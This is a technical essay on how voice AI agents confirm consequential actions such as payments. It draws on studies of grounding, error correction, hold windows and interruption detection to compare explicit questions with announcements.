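Psychologists use the term "grounding" for the way people make sure they have understood each other. Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer (1989) described it as a two-phase process in which one person presents a message and the other shows whether they understood it. Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, divide the second person's signals into "go on" and "go back". A plain answer is a "go on" signal, because someone who replies "From Eindhoven to Reuver" has evidently understood a question about stations.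 "Go back" signals, such as corrections and repetitions, take more effort, which makes them harder to miss.

Clark and Brennan wrote in 1991 that people look for only as much evidence of understanding as their purpose requires. Someone who hears that a party starts at eight will say "great", while someone taking down a phone number repeats the digits. People also try to use no more effort than they have to, a principle that *Making grounding decisions* (Skantze, 2007) takes from Clark's later work.

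By the same standard, a voice agent can start a song and use the first bars to show that it picked the right one, but it needs evidence that a payment is right before it sends the money.

Language models may be poor judges of how much evidence is enough. The 2024 paper *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* points out that speakers and listeners build understanding together, while an overhearer can only guess at what they meant. It argues that models trained on records of other people's conversations are in the overhearer's position. People also vary in when they ask for clarification, so the training data contains no single right answer. It is safer for a designer to set the rule for each tool than to leave the choice to the model.

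### One request, four confirmations

The four common ways to confirm a request differ most in what happens if the customer says nothing.

| Form | What the agent says | If the customer says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | "Shall I send four hundred pounds to Dana?" | The agent doesn't send the money |
| Implicit confirmation | "Four hundred pounds to Dana. Which account should it come from?" | The agent keeps Dana as the payee and asks about the account again |
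| Read-back of one detail | "Dana, spelled D-A-N-A?" | The name stays unconfirmed |
| Announcement with a hold window | "I'm sending four hundred pounds to Dana." | The agent sends the money when the window closes |

When an agent reads back a detail, it is checking that detail, not asking for permission to act. A customer who says "yes" to "D-A-N-A?" has only confirmed the spelling, so the agent still has to ask about the payment.

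Implicit confirmation is efficient when the agent is right, because the customer can simply answer the next question. When the agent is wrong, the customer has to reject the agent's assumption as well as answer the question. Krahmer and colleagues studied 120 calls to two Dutch train-timetable systems. One caller asked to go from Eindhoven to Reuver, and the system replied, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" The caller repeated the route and gave a time, but didn't name a day.

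Callers answered an explicit confirmation question in 1.7 words on average when the details were correct, and 3.4 when a detail was wrong. After an implicit confirmation, they used 3.2 words when the details were correct and 7.1 when they weren't. Longer replies also give the recogniser more words to get wrong, and accuracy matters most when the caller is correcting a mistake.

### The arguments for asking, acting and announcing

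One argument for always asking before a consequential action is that the customer has to respond before the agent moves any money. The agent then can't mistake silence from a dropped call or a distracted customer for agreement. The customer can confirm the details with one word, and the question gives them an obvious chance to object.

One argument for acting at once and making the action easy to undo is that confirmation questions delay customers whom the agent already understood. If the agent gets 96% of transfers right, 24 out of 25 questions are unnecessary, and each one gets the customer used to saying "yes" without listening. People may also judge results better than proposals. They notice the wrong song as soon as it plays, but they might agree to a title they only half heard. A good undo also helps customers who confirmed correctly and then changed their minds. A confirmation question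 can catch an error only before the action, but Xu and colleagues identify two later opportunities to contain one, when the system observes the result and just before it reports success.

Announcing an action and waiting for an objection is closest to how people talk. Listeners show what they understood by how they carry on, and speakers object if they were misunderstood. A satisfied customer needn't reply, and the conversation can continue during the wait. In *When2Talk* (2026), a study of in-car agents, participants generally wanted prompt acknowledgement of consequential events, but several said a short one would do. Some thought the view of the road and the car's own response were enough. A customer on the phone to a bank has no such cues, so the announcement has to include the details.

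For final actions, such as a transfer to another person, the only choice is between asking for confirmation and announcing the action. The right choice depends on how often people notice a wrong detail and say so.

### How many wrong details people let pass

Several studies have counted the errors that people missed or ignored when they could have corrected them. *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007) analysed 449 sessions with RoomLine, a telephone system for booking conference rooms. RoomLine sometimes asked "Did you say 10 a.m.?" and sometimes moved on with "starting at 2 p.m. … until what time?" Skantze's system guided 16 people through a virtual city and often included what it had heard in its next question, as in "Ok, a red building, can you see a tree in front of you?"

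*Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface* (Zaroukian, Bakdash and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 161 people typed reports into a smartphone app. The app rewrote each report in a stricter form of English and prompted the person to accept or reject the new version. When one participant wrote that the lion does not play sport, the app proposed "there is a sport named 'does not play'".

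In air traffic control, trained pilots repeat instructions back and trained controllers listen for mistakes, as the customer must when an agent reads back an order. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) examined 48 hours of recordings from eight American facilities and found errors in about 1% of the read-backs.

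| Study | How people could catch the error | Errors they didn't correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bohus | Answering an explicit spoken question | 10% of 279 |
| Bohus | Objecting to an implicit confirmation | 52% of 229 at first, 30% in the end |
| Skantze | Objecting to a short phrase in the system's next question | 82% |
| Zaroukian and colleagues | Pressing "reject" on a screen | 57% of 184 |
| Cardosi and colleagues | Listening to a pilot's read-back | 40% of 81 |

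Bohus's two rows make the fairest comparison because they come from the same callers and the same system. Explicit questions caught 90% of errors, and implicit confirmations caught 48% straight away. Both results are close to the rates assumed in the earlier cost comparison, which were 90% for questions and half for announcements. The two groups weren't perfectly matched because RoomLine usually asked explicitly when its confidence was lower and chose at random only a fifth of the time.

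Callers mostly ignored errors that didn't affect the task. For example, if RoomLine wrongly noted that someone wanted a whiteboard, the caller could still book a suitable room. Of the 118 wrong details that callers let pass at first, they corrected 49 later, and 47 of those affected the task. They never corrected another 14 that affected it. This is good evidence for acting first when an action is reversible, because people will often go back and correct the errors that matter. It is less reassuring for payments, because the money has already been sent if the caller corrects the error two turns later.

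Skantze attributes the 82% partly to the system's flat intonation and partly to users' unfamiliarity with such short phrases. A modern agent would probably do better. But if customers corrected only 18% of wrong announcements about a restaurant booking, the expected loss with an announcement would be slightly over ten pence, no better than booking at once, so announcing helps only if customers recognise it as a chance to object.

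### Saying yes out of habit

In one experiment, the app was right about 92% of the time, and participants accepted more than 90% of its proposals. Zaroukian and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suspect automation bias, a tendency to trust a system because it is usually right. Participants who could see a shared display of their team's progress accepted 65% of the app's wrong interpretations, compared with 43% for those who couldn't. The display may have increased their trust in the app or distracted them.

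The stricter English was also unfamiliar, so some people may have read a wrong interpretation carefully and still thought it was right. Zaroukian and colleagues didn't report whether acceptance rose as the task went on, so their result shows that people often approve mistakes but not that repetition causes it. The risk may be lower for spoken questions, since only about 1% of Bohus's callers answered "yes" when RoomLine asked about a wrong detail. But those callers were booking rooms as part of a study, and people who confirm many orders a week may listen less carefully.

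Even if a question before the £400 transfer caught only 43% of errors, the worse rate, it would prevent an average loss of £1.03, about ten times what it costs to ask. The risk of habitual answers is therefore a reason to cut unnecessary questions about songs and searches, but not the one about the payment.

Controllers failed to correct 55% of wrong headings but only 21% of wrong altitudes. In one case, a controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and slow to 210 knots, then didn't notice when the pilot swapped the numbers. Cardosi and colleagues note that both numbers ended in "ten", which probably made the swap harder to hear.

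A later study found much higher rates, with errors in 6% of read-backs and 92% of those errors uncorrected. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017) review these studies in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* and report that different methods may explain the gap. They also estimate that only about one uncorrected error in 163,000 puts an aircraft on a runway without permission. Controllers keep monitoring aircraft after the read-back, whereas a bank customer who misses a wrong name may not find out until the real payee complains.

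### What asking adds to a call

Nuance, which makes software for automated phone lines, warns in *Requesting confirmation* that unnecessary confirmation can double the length of an interaction. The added length matters to customers, since in Skantze's experiment the total number of syllables that the user and the system spoke was the best predictor of satisfaction, accounting for about 62% of the variation.

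Misunderstandings take up syllables too. When the system accepted a wrong destination, it took about 262 syllables to reach that place or for the user to restate the goal. Skantze's averages make it possible to compare the options for a request such as "I want to go to an ATM":

- Accepting the request at once costs nothing if it is right and 262 syllables if it is wrong.
- Repeating "an ATM" in the next question costs about 3 syllables if it is right. If it is wrong, it costs about 4 plus an 82% chance of the full 262, or 219 on average.
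- Asking "An ATM?" costs about 9 syllables if it is right, because a third of users failed to confirm a correct question and the system had to collect the information again. If it is wrong, it costs about 5.

Weighting these costs by the chance of an error gives the expected number of extra syllables:

| Chance that the destination is wrong | Accept at once | Implicit confirmation | Explicit confirmation |
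|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **5.2** | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 26.2 | 24.7 | **8.9** |

Asking takes less talk than accepting when the chance of an error passes about 3.5%. On these figures, implicit confirmation never takes the least talk, because so few people corrected it. Skantze hadn't yet tested the method in a running system, and the values would change with better wording. But the result undermines the idea that avoiding questions always makes a conversation shorter. The figures count only talk, and adding the money lost in a wrong transfer would favour asking even more.

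*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) provides the clearest recent figures on how much time confirmation takes. It tested how well voice agents collect names, addresses, codes and other exact details. The agent phoned a simulated caller about a record with missing fields and had to enter each value exactly. In one condition, the agent decided for itself when to check a value. In the other, it had instructions to ask for the value, have the caller spell it or read it back, correct it, confirm it, and then submit it.

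Ray and Barres counted a task as a robust success only if the agent got it right in ordinary conditions, with heavy noise, and with interruptions. Agents that chose their own checks met this standard on 14–41% of tasks, and agents with prescribed steps on 37–54%. The prescribed steps added 21–28 seconds to each call. If a customer's time is worth £15 an hour, 25 seconds costs about ten pence, the same as the earlier estimate for a question.

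Agents didn't choose well when to check. The OpenAI and Google models verified about 65% of the values they had got wrong, but also 50% of those they had got right, while xAI's model verified nearly everything. Success varied by 15–28 percentage points between the best and worst caller voices, yet no model checked more often with the voice it understood least. A customer whose accent the agent handles badly would get more errors but no more checks. Fixed confirmation rules for each kind of detail would at least give that customer the same checks as everyone else.

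### When the customer says no

Catching an error doesn't guarantee that the agent will correct it. In Ray and Barres's tests, agents that checked a wrong value ended with the right one only 24–37% of the time, even though the simulated caller spelled accurately and corrected every faulty read-back. Agents often repeated the original error or invented a new value. Among 347 values that started out wrong, the share that ended up right was 10% with no check, 26% with a read-back, 24% with spelling and 35% with both. The agents chose which values to check, so the differences aren't purely the effect of the checks.

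The models predate GPT-Live and Gemini 4 Live, so newer ones may repair more. The weakness was in handling speech, since an agent given the same 200 tasks as text passed them all.

This separates two outcomes that the cost rule treated as one. If an agent hears "no" and can't find the right name, it can still choose not to pay, so the customer loses time but no money. In the benchmark, the agents could submit a value that was still wrong. For a final action, the application should require a "yes" to the exact details in the current tool call, and a new "yes" if the agent changes the payee.

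Asking the same question again may not help. Krahmer and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which the chance of a recognition error was 16% after a correct recognition but 44% after an error. They suggest that people over-pronounce words when they notice a problem, which made their speech harder for recognisers of the time to understand. After a second failure, an agent should try something different, such as offering two names to choose from or sending the details to the customer's phone.

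When a caller corrects one detail, the agent should also keep the details that were right. In the Eindhoven call, the system eventually asked about a trip from Eindhoven to Zutphen at 20.00 that day. Only Zutphen was wrong, and the caller said so, but the system discarded everything and asked for both stations again.

A better method treats the reply as evidence about each possible value. In one of Bohus's examples, a system gives "Boston" a 23% chance of being the departure city and asks, "Did you say Boston?" The recogniser returns "no" along with something like "Austin" or "Aspen". The system then cuts Boston to 10% and raises Aspen to 42% and Austin to 23%. Bohus and Rudnicky found in *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems* (2005) that a model trained to make such updates significantly outperformed the simple rules that most systems used.

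The agent's speech can also introduce errors. Ray and Barres found clear defects, such as a missing or mispronounced word, in 2–4% of agents' utterances. The simulated caller received the intended text, so these defects didn't affect the scores, but a real customer would hear them. A customer might reject a correct record because the agent misspoke, or approve a wrong one because the audio happened to sound right. *EVA-Bench* (2026) therefore compares the agent's audio with the intended text and counts one wrong letter in a booking code as a failure. Developers should test read-backs the same way.

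### How long an announcement should wait

An announcement gives the customer a chance to object only if the agent can still stop the action when the objection arrives. The hold window therefore has to cover three delays:

hold window = time to begin a correction + time to detect it + time to cancel the action

The time window should start when the customer hears the doubtful detail, which may be later than when the agent generates the audio. Otherwise, part of the window would pass before the customer has heard the detail.

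A window based on the average time to begin a correction would close before many customers had spoken. Usually, most people reply quickly, but a few take several seconds to remember a name or look at a bill. Krahmer and colleagues report that replies also often started late when the system's question contained an error.

Suppose half of customers' corrections begin within 0.7 seconds, roughly the face-to-face figure for starting a repair, and the rest follow a typical long-tailed curve. The average is then about 1.0 second, but 5% of corrections take more than 2.6 seconds to begin and 1% take more than 4.5. These numbers are illustrative, and a developer should replace them with timings from real calls. The example also allows 0.3 seconds to detect speech and 0.2 seconds to cancel the action.

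The last column below shows how many wrong announcements the agent would stop if 48% of customers objected, as Bohus found for implicit confirmations.

| Time allowed to begin a correction | Hold window | Share of objections that arrive in time | Share of all wrong announcements stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 second (the average) | 1.5 seconds | About 66% | About 32% |
| 2.0 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 90% | 44% |
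| 2.6 seconds | 3.1 seconds | 95% | 46% |
| 4.5 seconds | 5.0 seconds | 99% | 48% |

A window based on the average misses about a third of the corrections customers try to make. Doubling it to about three seconds catches most of those. Extending it from three seconds to five stops only two more errors in a hundred, because most of the remaining errors involve customers who were never going to object.

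The 0.3-second allowance works only if the agent pauses the countdown as soon as it detects speech, before interpreting the words. The fastest of the three services that Ray and colleagues tested took 0.90 seconds to respond. In one of their calls, Gemini Live stopped talking when the customer interrupted, then said nothing for five seconds. An agent that keeps counting down while it interprets an objection could easily carry out the action first. If the sound turns out to be a cough or a remark to someone else, the countdown can resume.

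A saved setting that gives some callers a longer silence threshold should extend their hold window too. For everyone else, a window of about three seconds suits a change to a restaurant booking, because fixing the booking after a late objection takes a phone call.

A question can be faster than an announcement. People usually answer a yes/no question in about a third of a second, so an agent that asks "Four hundred pounds to Dana?" can often proceed within a second, while an agent that makes an announcement has to wait three. An announcement saves the customer the effort of answering, and the agent can end the wait early if the customer says "yes" or "great".

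### Why silence isn't consent to a final action

Every hold window in the table stops fewer than half of the wrong announcements. Bohus's callers also had another question to answer, so customers who hear only an announcement may object more often. Still, the same data show that a lack of objection is weak evidence that the agent got it right.

RoomLine confirmed 783 details implicitly, and 229 of them (29%) were wrong. Callers didn't challenge 118 of the wrong ones, so even if they challenged none of the correct ones, about 18% of the unchallenged details were wrong. When RoomLine asked explicitly, 19% of the details were wrong, but only about three of the nearly 1,100 "yes" answers approved a wrong one.

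| | Wrong before the customer's reply | Wrong after no objection | Wrong after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit confirmation | 29% | About 18% | |
| Explicit confirmation | 19% | | About 0.3% |

After RoomLine confirmed a detail with a customer, its original rules raised the system's confidence in that detail to 95% if the customer's reply was anything other than an objection or a new value. Such details were correct closer to 82% of the time. If an agent used this score to decide whether to pay someone, the confirmation step would make it overconfident.

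The customer may not reply to an announcement, and the agent may not know how much of it the customer heard. In one call that Ray and colleagues simulated, the agent began "To confirm, you want to exchange the puzzle", and the customer told someone else to wait a moment. The agent broke off, so the customer never heard the whole question. A timer started at that point would have counted down to an action the customer didn't know about.

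A customer can also say "yes" by mistake, but at least they say it after hearing the details. For an action that can't be reversed, the agent should wait for a "yes", ask again if it doesn't come, and not go ahead if there is still no "yes". The customer can repeat the request later, but may not be able to get the money back.

### Wording the question

A confirmation question should include the detail most likely to be wrong, such as the name if names cause most of the errors. "Shall I go ahead?" gives the customer nothing to check. Details that sound similar need extra wording to tell them apart, such as "fifty, five-zero" or "Dana, with an A at the end". Including the total also helps, since a customer who misses "fifty" may still notice £450.

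Agents should check names more carefully than dates. In Ray and Barres's benchmark, agents that chose their own checks achieved robust success on 60% of dates and 47% of phone numbers, but on only 30% of personal names, 8% of email addresses and 2% of medications. Dates follow a fixed pattern, while an unfamiliar drug name is hard to predict. An agent can reasonably repeat a date once, but it should ask for the spelling of a drug and then repeat it letter by letter.

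A confirmation question should usually end with the doubtful detail. "Shall I send four hundred pounds to Dana?" puts the name right before the customer's turn to speak. "Shall I send Dana four hundred pounds from the joint account?" makes the customer remember the name while listening to the rest. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) cites research in which sounds began to fade from memory after about two seconds unless the listener rehearsed them. Announcements are an exception if the agent listens well while it speaks, because naming the payee early gives the customer more time to interrupt.

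A voice agent can confirm a few related details in one question. Nuance recommends this because checking each one separately is slow. Error rates in air traffic control suggest a limit. Pilots misread fewer than 1% of messages with up to three pieces of information, but 1.5% of those with four and 3.6% of those with five. The rate fell for longer messages, though there were few errors to count. Prinzo and colleagues found the same general rise in 50 hours of newer recordings and recommended shorter messages. An amount and a payee fit comfortably in one question, but adding the account, date and reference would probably be too much.

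Agents should check difficult details individually before confirming them as part of a group. On tasks with several fields in Ray and Barres's benchmark, agents completed 64% when they submitted everything at once and 82% when the system validated each field and let them retry. The design doesn't show whether the validation or the retries helped more. A travel-booking agent could settle the spelling of a passenger's name first, then confirm the name, flight and price together before paying.

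Long tasks also benefit from a check in the middle. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents that did tasks on a screen, using a model of expected delays to choose when to ask. Of 48 people, 39 preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. A mistake found at the end could force the agent to redo everything after it. But checking each step is no better. "I'd rather do it myself," said one participant in an earlier part of the study.

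Varying the form of a question can make repeated checks less tiresome. *Lexical Acquisition during Dialogues through Implicit Confirmation* describes a user study in which repeating the same type of question annoyed people even when its content was correct. The agent might use an implicit confirmation for a delivery time, a short read-back for a postcode and a full question for the payment. This variation also helps customers notice which question matters. Rewording the payment question at random would make it harder to recognise, so its form should stay fairly steady while the others vary.

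The agent has to accept "no, Dana" as a complete correction, because the customer has rejected one detail and supplied its replacement. The agent should change the payee, keep the £400 and ask "Four hundred pounds to Dana?" It should not reply "So that's a no?" or ask for the amount again.

A reply of just "Dana" should also work. When the Dutch systems asked an explicit question that contained an error, only 57% of callers' replies included "no" or an equivalent, but 73% included a corrected detail. Bohus found that 27% of replies to a wrong question contained neither "yes" nor "no", and about 70% of those repeated the right value. Recognisers also miss some objections. In Bohus's recordings, 72% of replies to a wrong question included a "no", but the system detected one in only 61%, partly because it mistook short words for similar-sounding ones.

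A "yes" isn't always approval. A caller asked to confirm a trip to Amsterdam Central Station might reply, "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel." Krahmer and colleagues trained a program to judge from a caller's reply whether the system had made an error. It was right 83% of the time when it looked only for confirming words such as "yes", 90% when it looked only for corrected details, and 96% when it used both. People had labelled the replies by hand, so a live system would do somewhat worse. But the two signals are simple enough to use as a rule for payments, where the agent releases the money only after a "yes" with no new or changed detail and holds it after any other reply.

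## Recognising a correction spoken over the agent

A rule that releases a payment only after a clear "yes" works when the customer waits for the question, but many won't. Someone who hears "I'm moving your table to eight" may say "no, seven" while the agent is still talking. An agent that announces its actions relies on catching such objections, but the microphone also picks up many other sounds.

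### What can arrive while the agent is speaking

*SpokenUS* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated caller, built to test voice agents, that interrupts for three reasons. It may correct an error, as when the agent begins "For two peo" and the caller says "No, it's three." It may ask about something unclear, such as "Which address?" Or it may have heard enough and say "Thank you!" when the agent has only said "Successfully". The agent should stop talking in all three cases, but a "thank you" gives it no reason to delay an action.

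The agent should keep talking through other sounds, but some are still a reason to wait before acting. The last column below is a design inference, since published tests of overlapping speech mostly measure the effect on the agent's speech.

| What the microphone picks up | Example | The agent's speech | The pending action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | "No, to Dana" | Stop | Suspend, then change the detail |
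| Request to stop | "Hang on" | Stop | Suspend until the customer says to go ahead |
| Question | "Which Dan?" | Stop and answer | Suspend until the customer has replied |
| Sign that the customer has heard enough | "Got it, thanks" | Stop | Leave as it is |
| Backchannel | "Mm-hm" | Continue | Suspend briefly, then resume; don't count it as a "yes" |
| Speech to someone else | "Dinner's at seven" | Continue | Suspend, then repeat any detail the customer may have missed |
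| Another person's voice | "Yes, do it" | Continue | Suspend, and check with the customer |
| Noise | A cough or a slammed door | Continue | Suspend briefly, then resume |
| The agent's own echo | "to Dan", from the loudspeaker | Continue | Ignore |

People already adapt to agents that react to every sound. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes a card game in which one player was learning the rules from ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on a phone in his hand. When he asked a question, another player mouthed and gestured the answer, apparently to keep the phone from picking up his own voice.

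### The agent's own echo

In *One Pepper, Every Door*, Allen Hutchison (2026) describes Pepper, a voice assistant he built with his father in mind, because his father finds screens hard to read. When he first demonstrated it, on an iPhone's loudspeaker, it kept cutting itself off. He reproduced the fault and found in the logs that the first two answers had stopped about 25 milliseconds in, although he hadn't said anything. Muting the microphone between questions stopped the problem. The microphone had been picking up Pepper's voice from the speaker, and the system had treated it as an interruption.

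He missed the fault because he first tested only on headphones, and he now advises testing on a speakerphone from the first day. He also points out that switching to a cascaded system would not have helped, because any speech detector has to separate the user's voice from the agent's.

Echo can interfere with an agent's actions as well as cut off its answers. If each echo suspended the pending action, a customer on speakerphone might never complete a booking. And if the agent said "Say yes to confirm", it might mistake its own "yes" for the customer's. Echo cancellation, which subtracts the agent's known output from the microphone signal, therefore has to come before any of the methods below.

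### Detecting any voice

The simplest barge-in detector is the system's existing voice activity detector. It stops the agent once speech has lasted longer than a set minimum, such as 0.3 seconds. The minimum filters out clicks and short coughs, but it delays the response to every real interruption by the same amount. It also can't separate "no" from "mm-hm", since "no" is often shorter. A detector that watches for the start of speech may also miss a customer who was already talking when the agent began.

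OpenAI's realtime service for developers has a setting that interrupts the agent when the service detects speech. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* also describes a "semantic" mode, which uses the words to estimate whether the user has finished. The start of detected speech triggers interruption in that mode too, according to the reference page for OpenAI's Ruby library, RubyDoc.info's *OpenAI::Models::Realtime::RealtimeAudioInputTurnDetection::SemanticVad*, so an "mm-hm" could still interrupt the agent.

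The agent can also miss short words. In a forum post, *Issues with realtime turn-taking*, a developer reported that the semantic mode often failed to pick up "yeah" or "sure", which the agent needed to hear before it sent a text message. Missing a "no" during a hold window is worse than missing a "yes", because the action goes ahead, whereas after a missed "yes" the agent only has to ask again.

Xia, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, measured both kinds of error. Their benchmark, SID-Bench, contains 3,200 clips of recorded human conversation, half in Chinese and half in English, and 500 clips of noise or near-silence. About two-thirds of the conversation clips contain a real interruption. In just over half of those, the speaker starts with a backchannel and then says something substantive, as in "mm-hm, no, to Dana". Language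 models marked the first word that showed the new intent, and alignment software found when that word began.

The benchmark gives every outcome a cost in seconds:

- If the system stops after the marked word, the cost is the delay.
- If it stops before that word, or for a backchannel or a noise, the cost is the full planned length of the turn.
- If it never stops, the cost is the length of the unwanted speech that the user has to sit through.
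- If it correctly talks through a backchannel, the cost is zero.

| System | What it reacts to | False stops | Average delay of correct stops (seconds) | Average time cost (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSMN-VAD | Any voice | 84.0% | 0 | 3.63 |
| Freeze-Omni | Any voice | 53.2% | 0.17 | 2.13 |
| FireRedChat | Voice, with better noise filtering | 47.6% | 1.05 | 2.63 |
| Xia and colleagues' classifier | Sound and meaning | 12.4% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
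| Moshi (English and noise only) | Full-duplex model | 11.8% | 2.52 | 3.19 |

Plain voice detection fired at the first sound, so it had no delay, but most of its stops were false. Better filtering helped, but unevenly. FireRedChat had fewer false alarms than Freeze-Omni on the noise and silence clips (49 against 77), but a higher average penalty, because its mistakes came during long stretches of sound such as rain or typing.

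SID-Bench's scoring suits an agent's speech, because an agent that falls silent at every "mm-hm" becomes tiresome to listen to. But if a user says "mm-hm, no, to Dana", the "mm-hm" is the right moment to pause a payment, and SID-Bench would count that pause as the kind of error it penalises most.

### Classifiers that use sound and words

Xia and colleagues' own classifier joins an audio encoder to a small language model. As each chunk of audio arrives, it assesses everything the user has said so far and outputs either "continue" or "interrupt". The system stops the agent only after three "interrupt" results in a row, so a single stray prediction can't cut it off. In training, the team also moved the correct answer to one word after the marked word, so that the model learned to wait for a little more evidence. Users lost a third as much time with this classifier as with the best of the other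 systems. However, the team labelled its training data the same way as the benchmark, which probably gave the classifier an advantage.

Some classifiers use sound alone. LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents, trained one on conversations between people. The model uses how sharply the speech begins, how long it lasts, and its pitch and rhythm. According to LiveKit's *Solving unwanted interruptions with Adaptive Interruption Handling*, the model typically needs 216 milliseconds of audio and rejects 51% of the barge-ins that voice detection would have accepted. With half a second of overlapping speech, it detected every real interruption in the company's own test data, and 86% of its detections were correct. About one stop in seven would therefore be a mistake, but this does little harm because the agent then resumes the audio where it left off, according to LiveKit's release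 notes.

A detector can also save time by reacting before the user's request is clear. *HiThink Turn* (2026) compares two ways of using the same model's predictions. In one, the system waited until the user's words called for a response. In the other, it could also act as soon as the opening words showed that the user was interrupting. The second method raised the success rate from 89% to 98% and cut the average decision time from 3.38 to 1.32 seconds. A payment agent could likewise suspend the payment at "no" and change the payee only after "to Dana".

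An agent sometimes needs context as well as the words to recognise a correction. "To Dana" is agreement if the agent has just said "to Dana", and a correction if it has just said "to Dan". *Same Words, Different Actions* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ECHO, a set of synthetic Chinese conversations that put the same remark in different contexts. In one group, the user says "gotta buy soy sauce" over the agent. If the agent is already listing groceries, this is a friendly comment, and the agent should carry on. If the user has declined to buy anything more and the agent is offering ribs anyway, it is a new request, and the agent should stop. In a third version, the user and the agent are playing chess, and the user is talking to themselves or to someone else in the room.

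A system passes a pair only if it makes the right choice in both contexts, so always stopping scores zero, as does never stopping.

| System | Stopped for interruptions | Kept talking through backchannels | Both right in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy Turn | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0% |
| SoulX-Duplug | 91.3% | 6.6% | 4% |
| Lychee-FD | 55.2% | 12.0% | 4% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 63.4% | 65.6% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading a transcript | 90.7% | 86.3% | 79% |

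Easy Turn has the best result in the first column, but it stopped for nearly everything. It received the overlapping remark without any context, so it could not tell the two situations apart. The other systems received varying amounts of context. The interruptions also had slightly emphasised openings, which may have made them easier to detect, and nobody knows how far the results carry over to natural speech in other languages.

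Gemini did well from text alone, but its pair score fell to 52% when the remark it should have ignored was addressed to someone else. It is often unclear from text who a remark is for. Zhao and colleagues add that the agent should generally leave such remarks out of its record of what the user has asked for. Otherwise, it could take "Dinner's at seven" as the new time for a restaurant booking.

An agent with a pending action has some context that these systems lacked, because the held tool call lists the payee and the amount. Ordinary code can compare any name or number in the overlapping speech with those in the call and treat a mismatch as a likely correction.

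### Models that decide continuously

A full-duplex model needs no separate interruption detector, but it doesn't always handle interruptions well. The ECHO scores of two full-duplex models, Lychee-FD and MiniCPM-o 4.5, are 50 points apart. On SID-Bench's English clips, Moshi stopped wrongly in only 1%, but took two and a half seconds to stop when it should have. Noise or near-silence also triggered it in 46% of the clips without speech.

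Tests of older commercial models, from 2024 and 2025, found a similar trade-off. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems with four kinds of overlapping speech. GPT-4o Realtime responded to 78% of interruptions and stopped talking in 0.23 seconds, but it also responded to 91% of remarks meant for someone else and 93% of background speech. Amazon's Nova Sonic correctly kept talking after 98% of backchannels and 98% of background speech, but it responded to only 24% of interruptions, so it would have talked over most customers who said "no, to Dana". None of these three benchmarks has published results for GPT-Live or Gemini 4 Live.

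Developers can't always adjust the balance. Pydantic, which publishes a library for building agents, says that GPT-Live and ElevenLabs Agents handle turn-taking on their own servers and ignore the library's settings for it. LiveKit's classifier has a similar limit. Campbell (2026), in *Configuring turn detection and interruptions in LiveKit Agents*, says that most of LiveKit's interruption options have no effect when a realtime model detects turns itself.

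The developer still controls what happens to tool calls. Hutchison gave up control of turn-taking when he adopted Google's Gemini Live, but his server sends every tool call through the same policy checks as a typed request. A rule that suspends actions could be added to those checks, whatever the voice model does with its speech.

### How quickly the voice can stop

After an agent detects an interruption, its speech synthesiser still has to stop, which adds to the delay. In *VoiceChat-TTS*, Casanova, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe an NVIDIA synthesiser that falls silent when it receives an interruption marker. In 200 test cases, they inserted the marker at the moment a recorded user began to interrupt, with and without ordinary code that forces the output to silence at that point.

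| | Learned response to the marker | Silence forced by code |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped within 320 milliseconds | 96.8% | 100% |
| Average time to stop | 228 milliseconds | 90 milliseconds |
| Speech still audible in the next second | 169 milliseconds | 56 milliseconds |

These figures exclude detection time because the team supplied the signal. Adding the average of 0.39 seconds that Xia and colleagues' classifier needed gives just under half a second from the customer's first meaningful word to the agent falling silent, though the two numbers come from different tests. The figures also cover only the agent's speech, not the pending action.

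Forcing silence in code worked better than relying on the model's training, and the same is likely true of blocking actions. When the application detects overlapping speech, it should block the tool call without waiting for a language model to output a stop instruction.

### Separate thresholds for speech and action

Most systems make one decision about overlapping speech, which is whether the agent should stop talking. An agent that takes actions has a second decision to make, and it can afford to be much quicker about it. A voice that breaks off at every cough is irritating, but a booking that goes through a second later is hardly noticeable. A very brief overlap can therefore suspend the pending action while the agent keeps talking:

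1. Any voice other than the agent's blocks the tool call as well as pausing the hold window.
2. The agent carries on speaking unless the classifier finds a probable interruption.
3. When the words are available, the application compares them with the held call, and resumes the countdown if the sound was only a backchannel or a cough.
4. A correction, a question or a request to stop keeps the action on hold until the agent and the customer have dealt with it.

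This is a design inference that none of the benchmarks above tests. The closest evidence is that Jarvis checks for unconfirmed speech before running a plan.

A worked example shows why the thresholds should differ. Suppose an agent announces changes to restaurant bookings and 1,000 overlaps occur during its hold windows. Of these, 100 are corrections and 900 are backchannels, noise or remarks to other people. A sensitive detector catches 99 of the corrections but reacts to 720 of the other sounds, while a strict one catches 90 corrections and reacts to 90 other sounds.

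As before, a wrong booking costs £2 and a customer's time is worth £15 an hour. A false suspension delays the booking by 1.2 seconds, which costs half a penny. If the agent falls silent by mistake and has to restart its sentence, the customer loses about five seconds, worth two pence. Talking over a customer who is making a correction costs three pence in irritation. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier examples.

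| Design | False stops and suspensions | Missed corrections | Talking over corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict detector controls both | £1.80 | £20.00 | £0.30 | £22.10 |
| Sensitive detector controls both | £14.40 | £2.00 | £0.03 | £16.43 |
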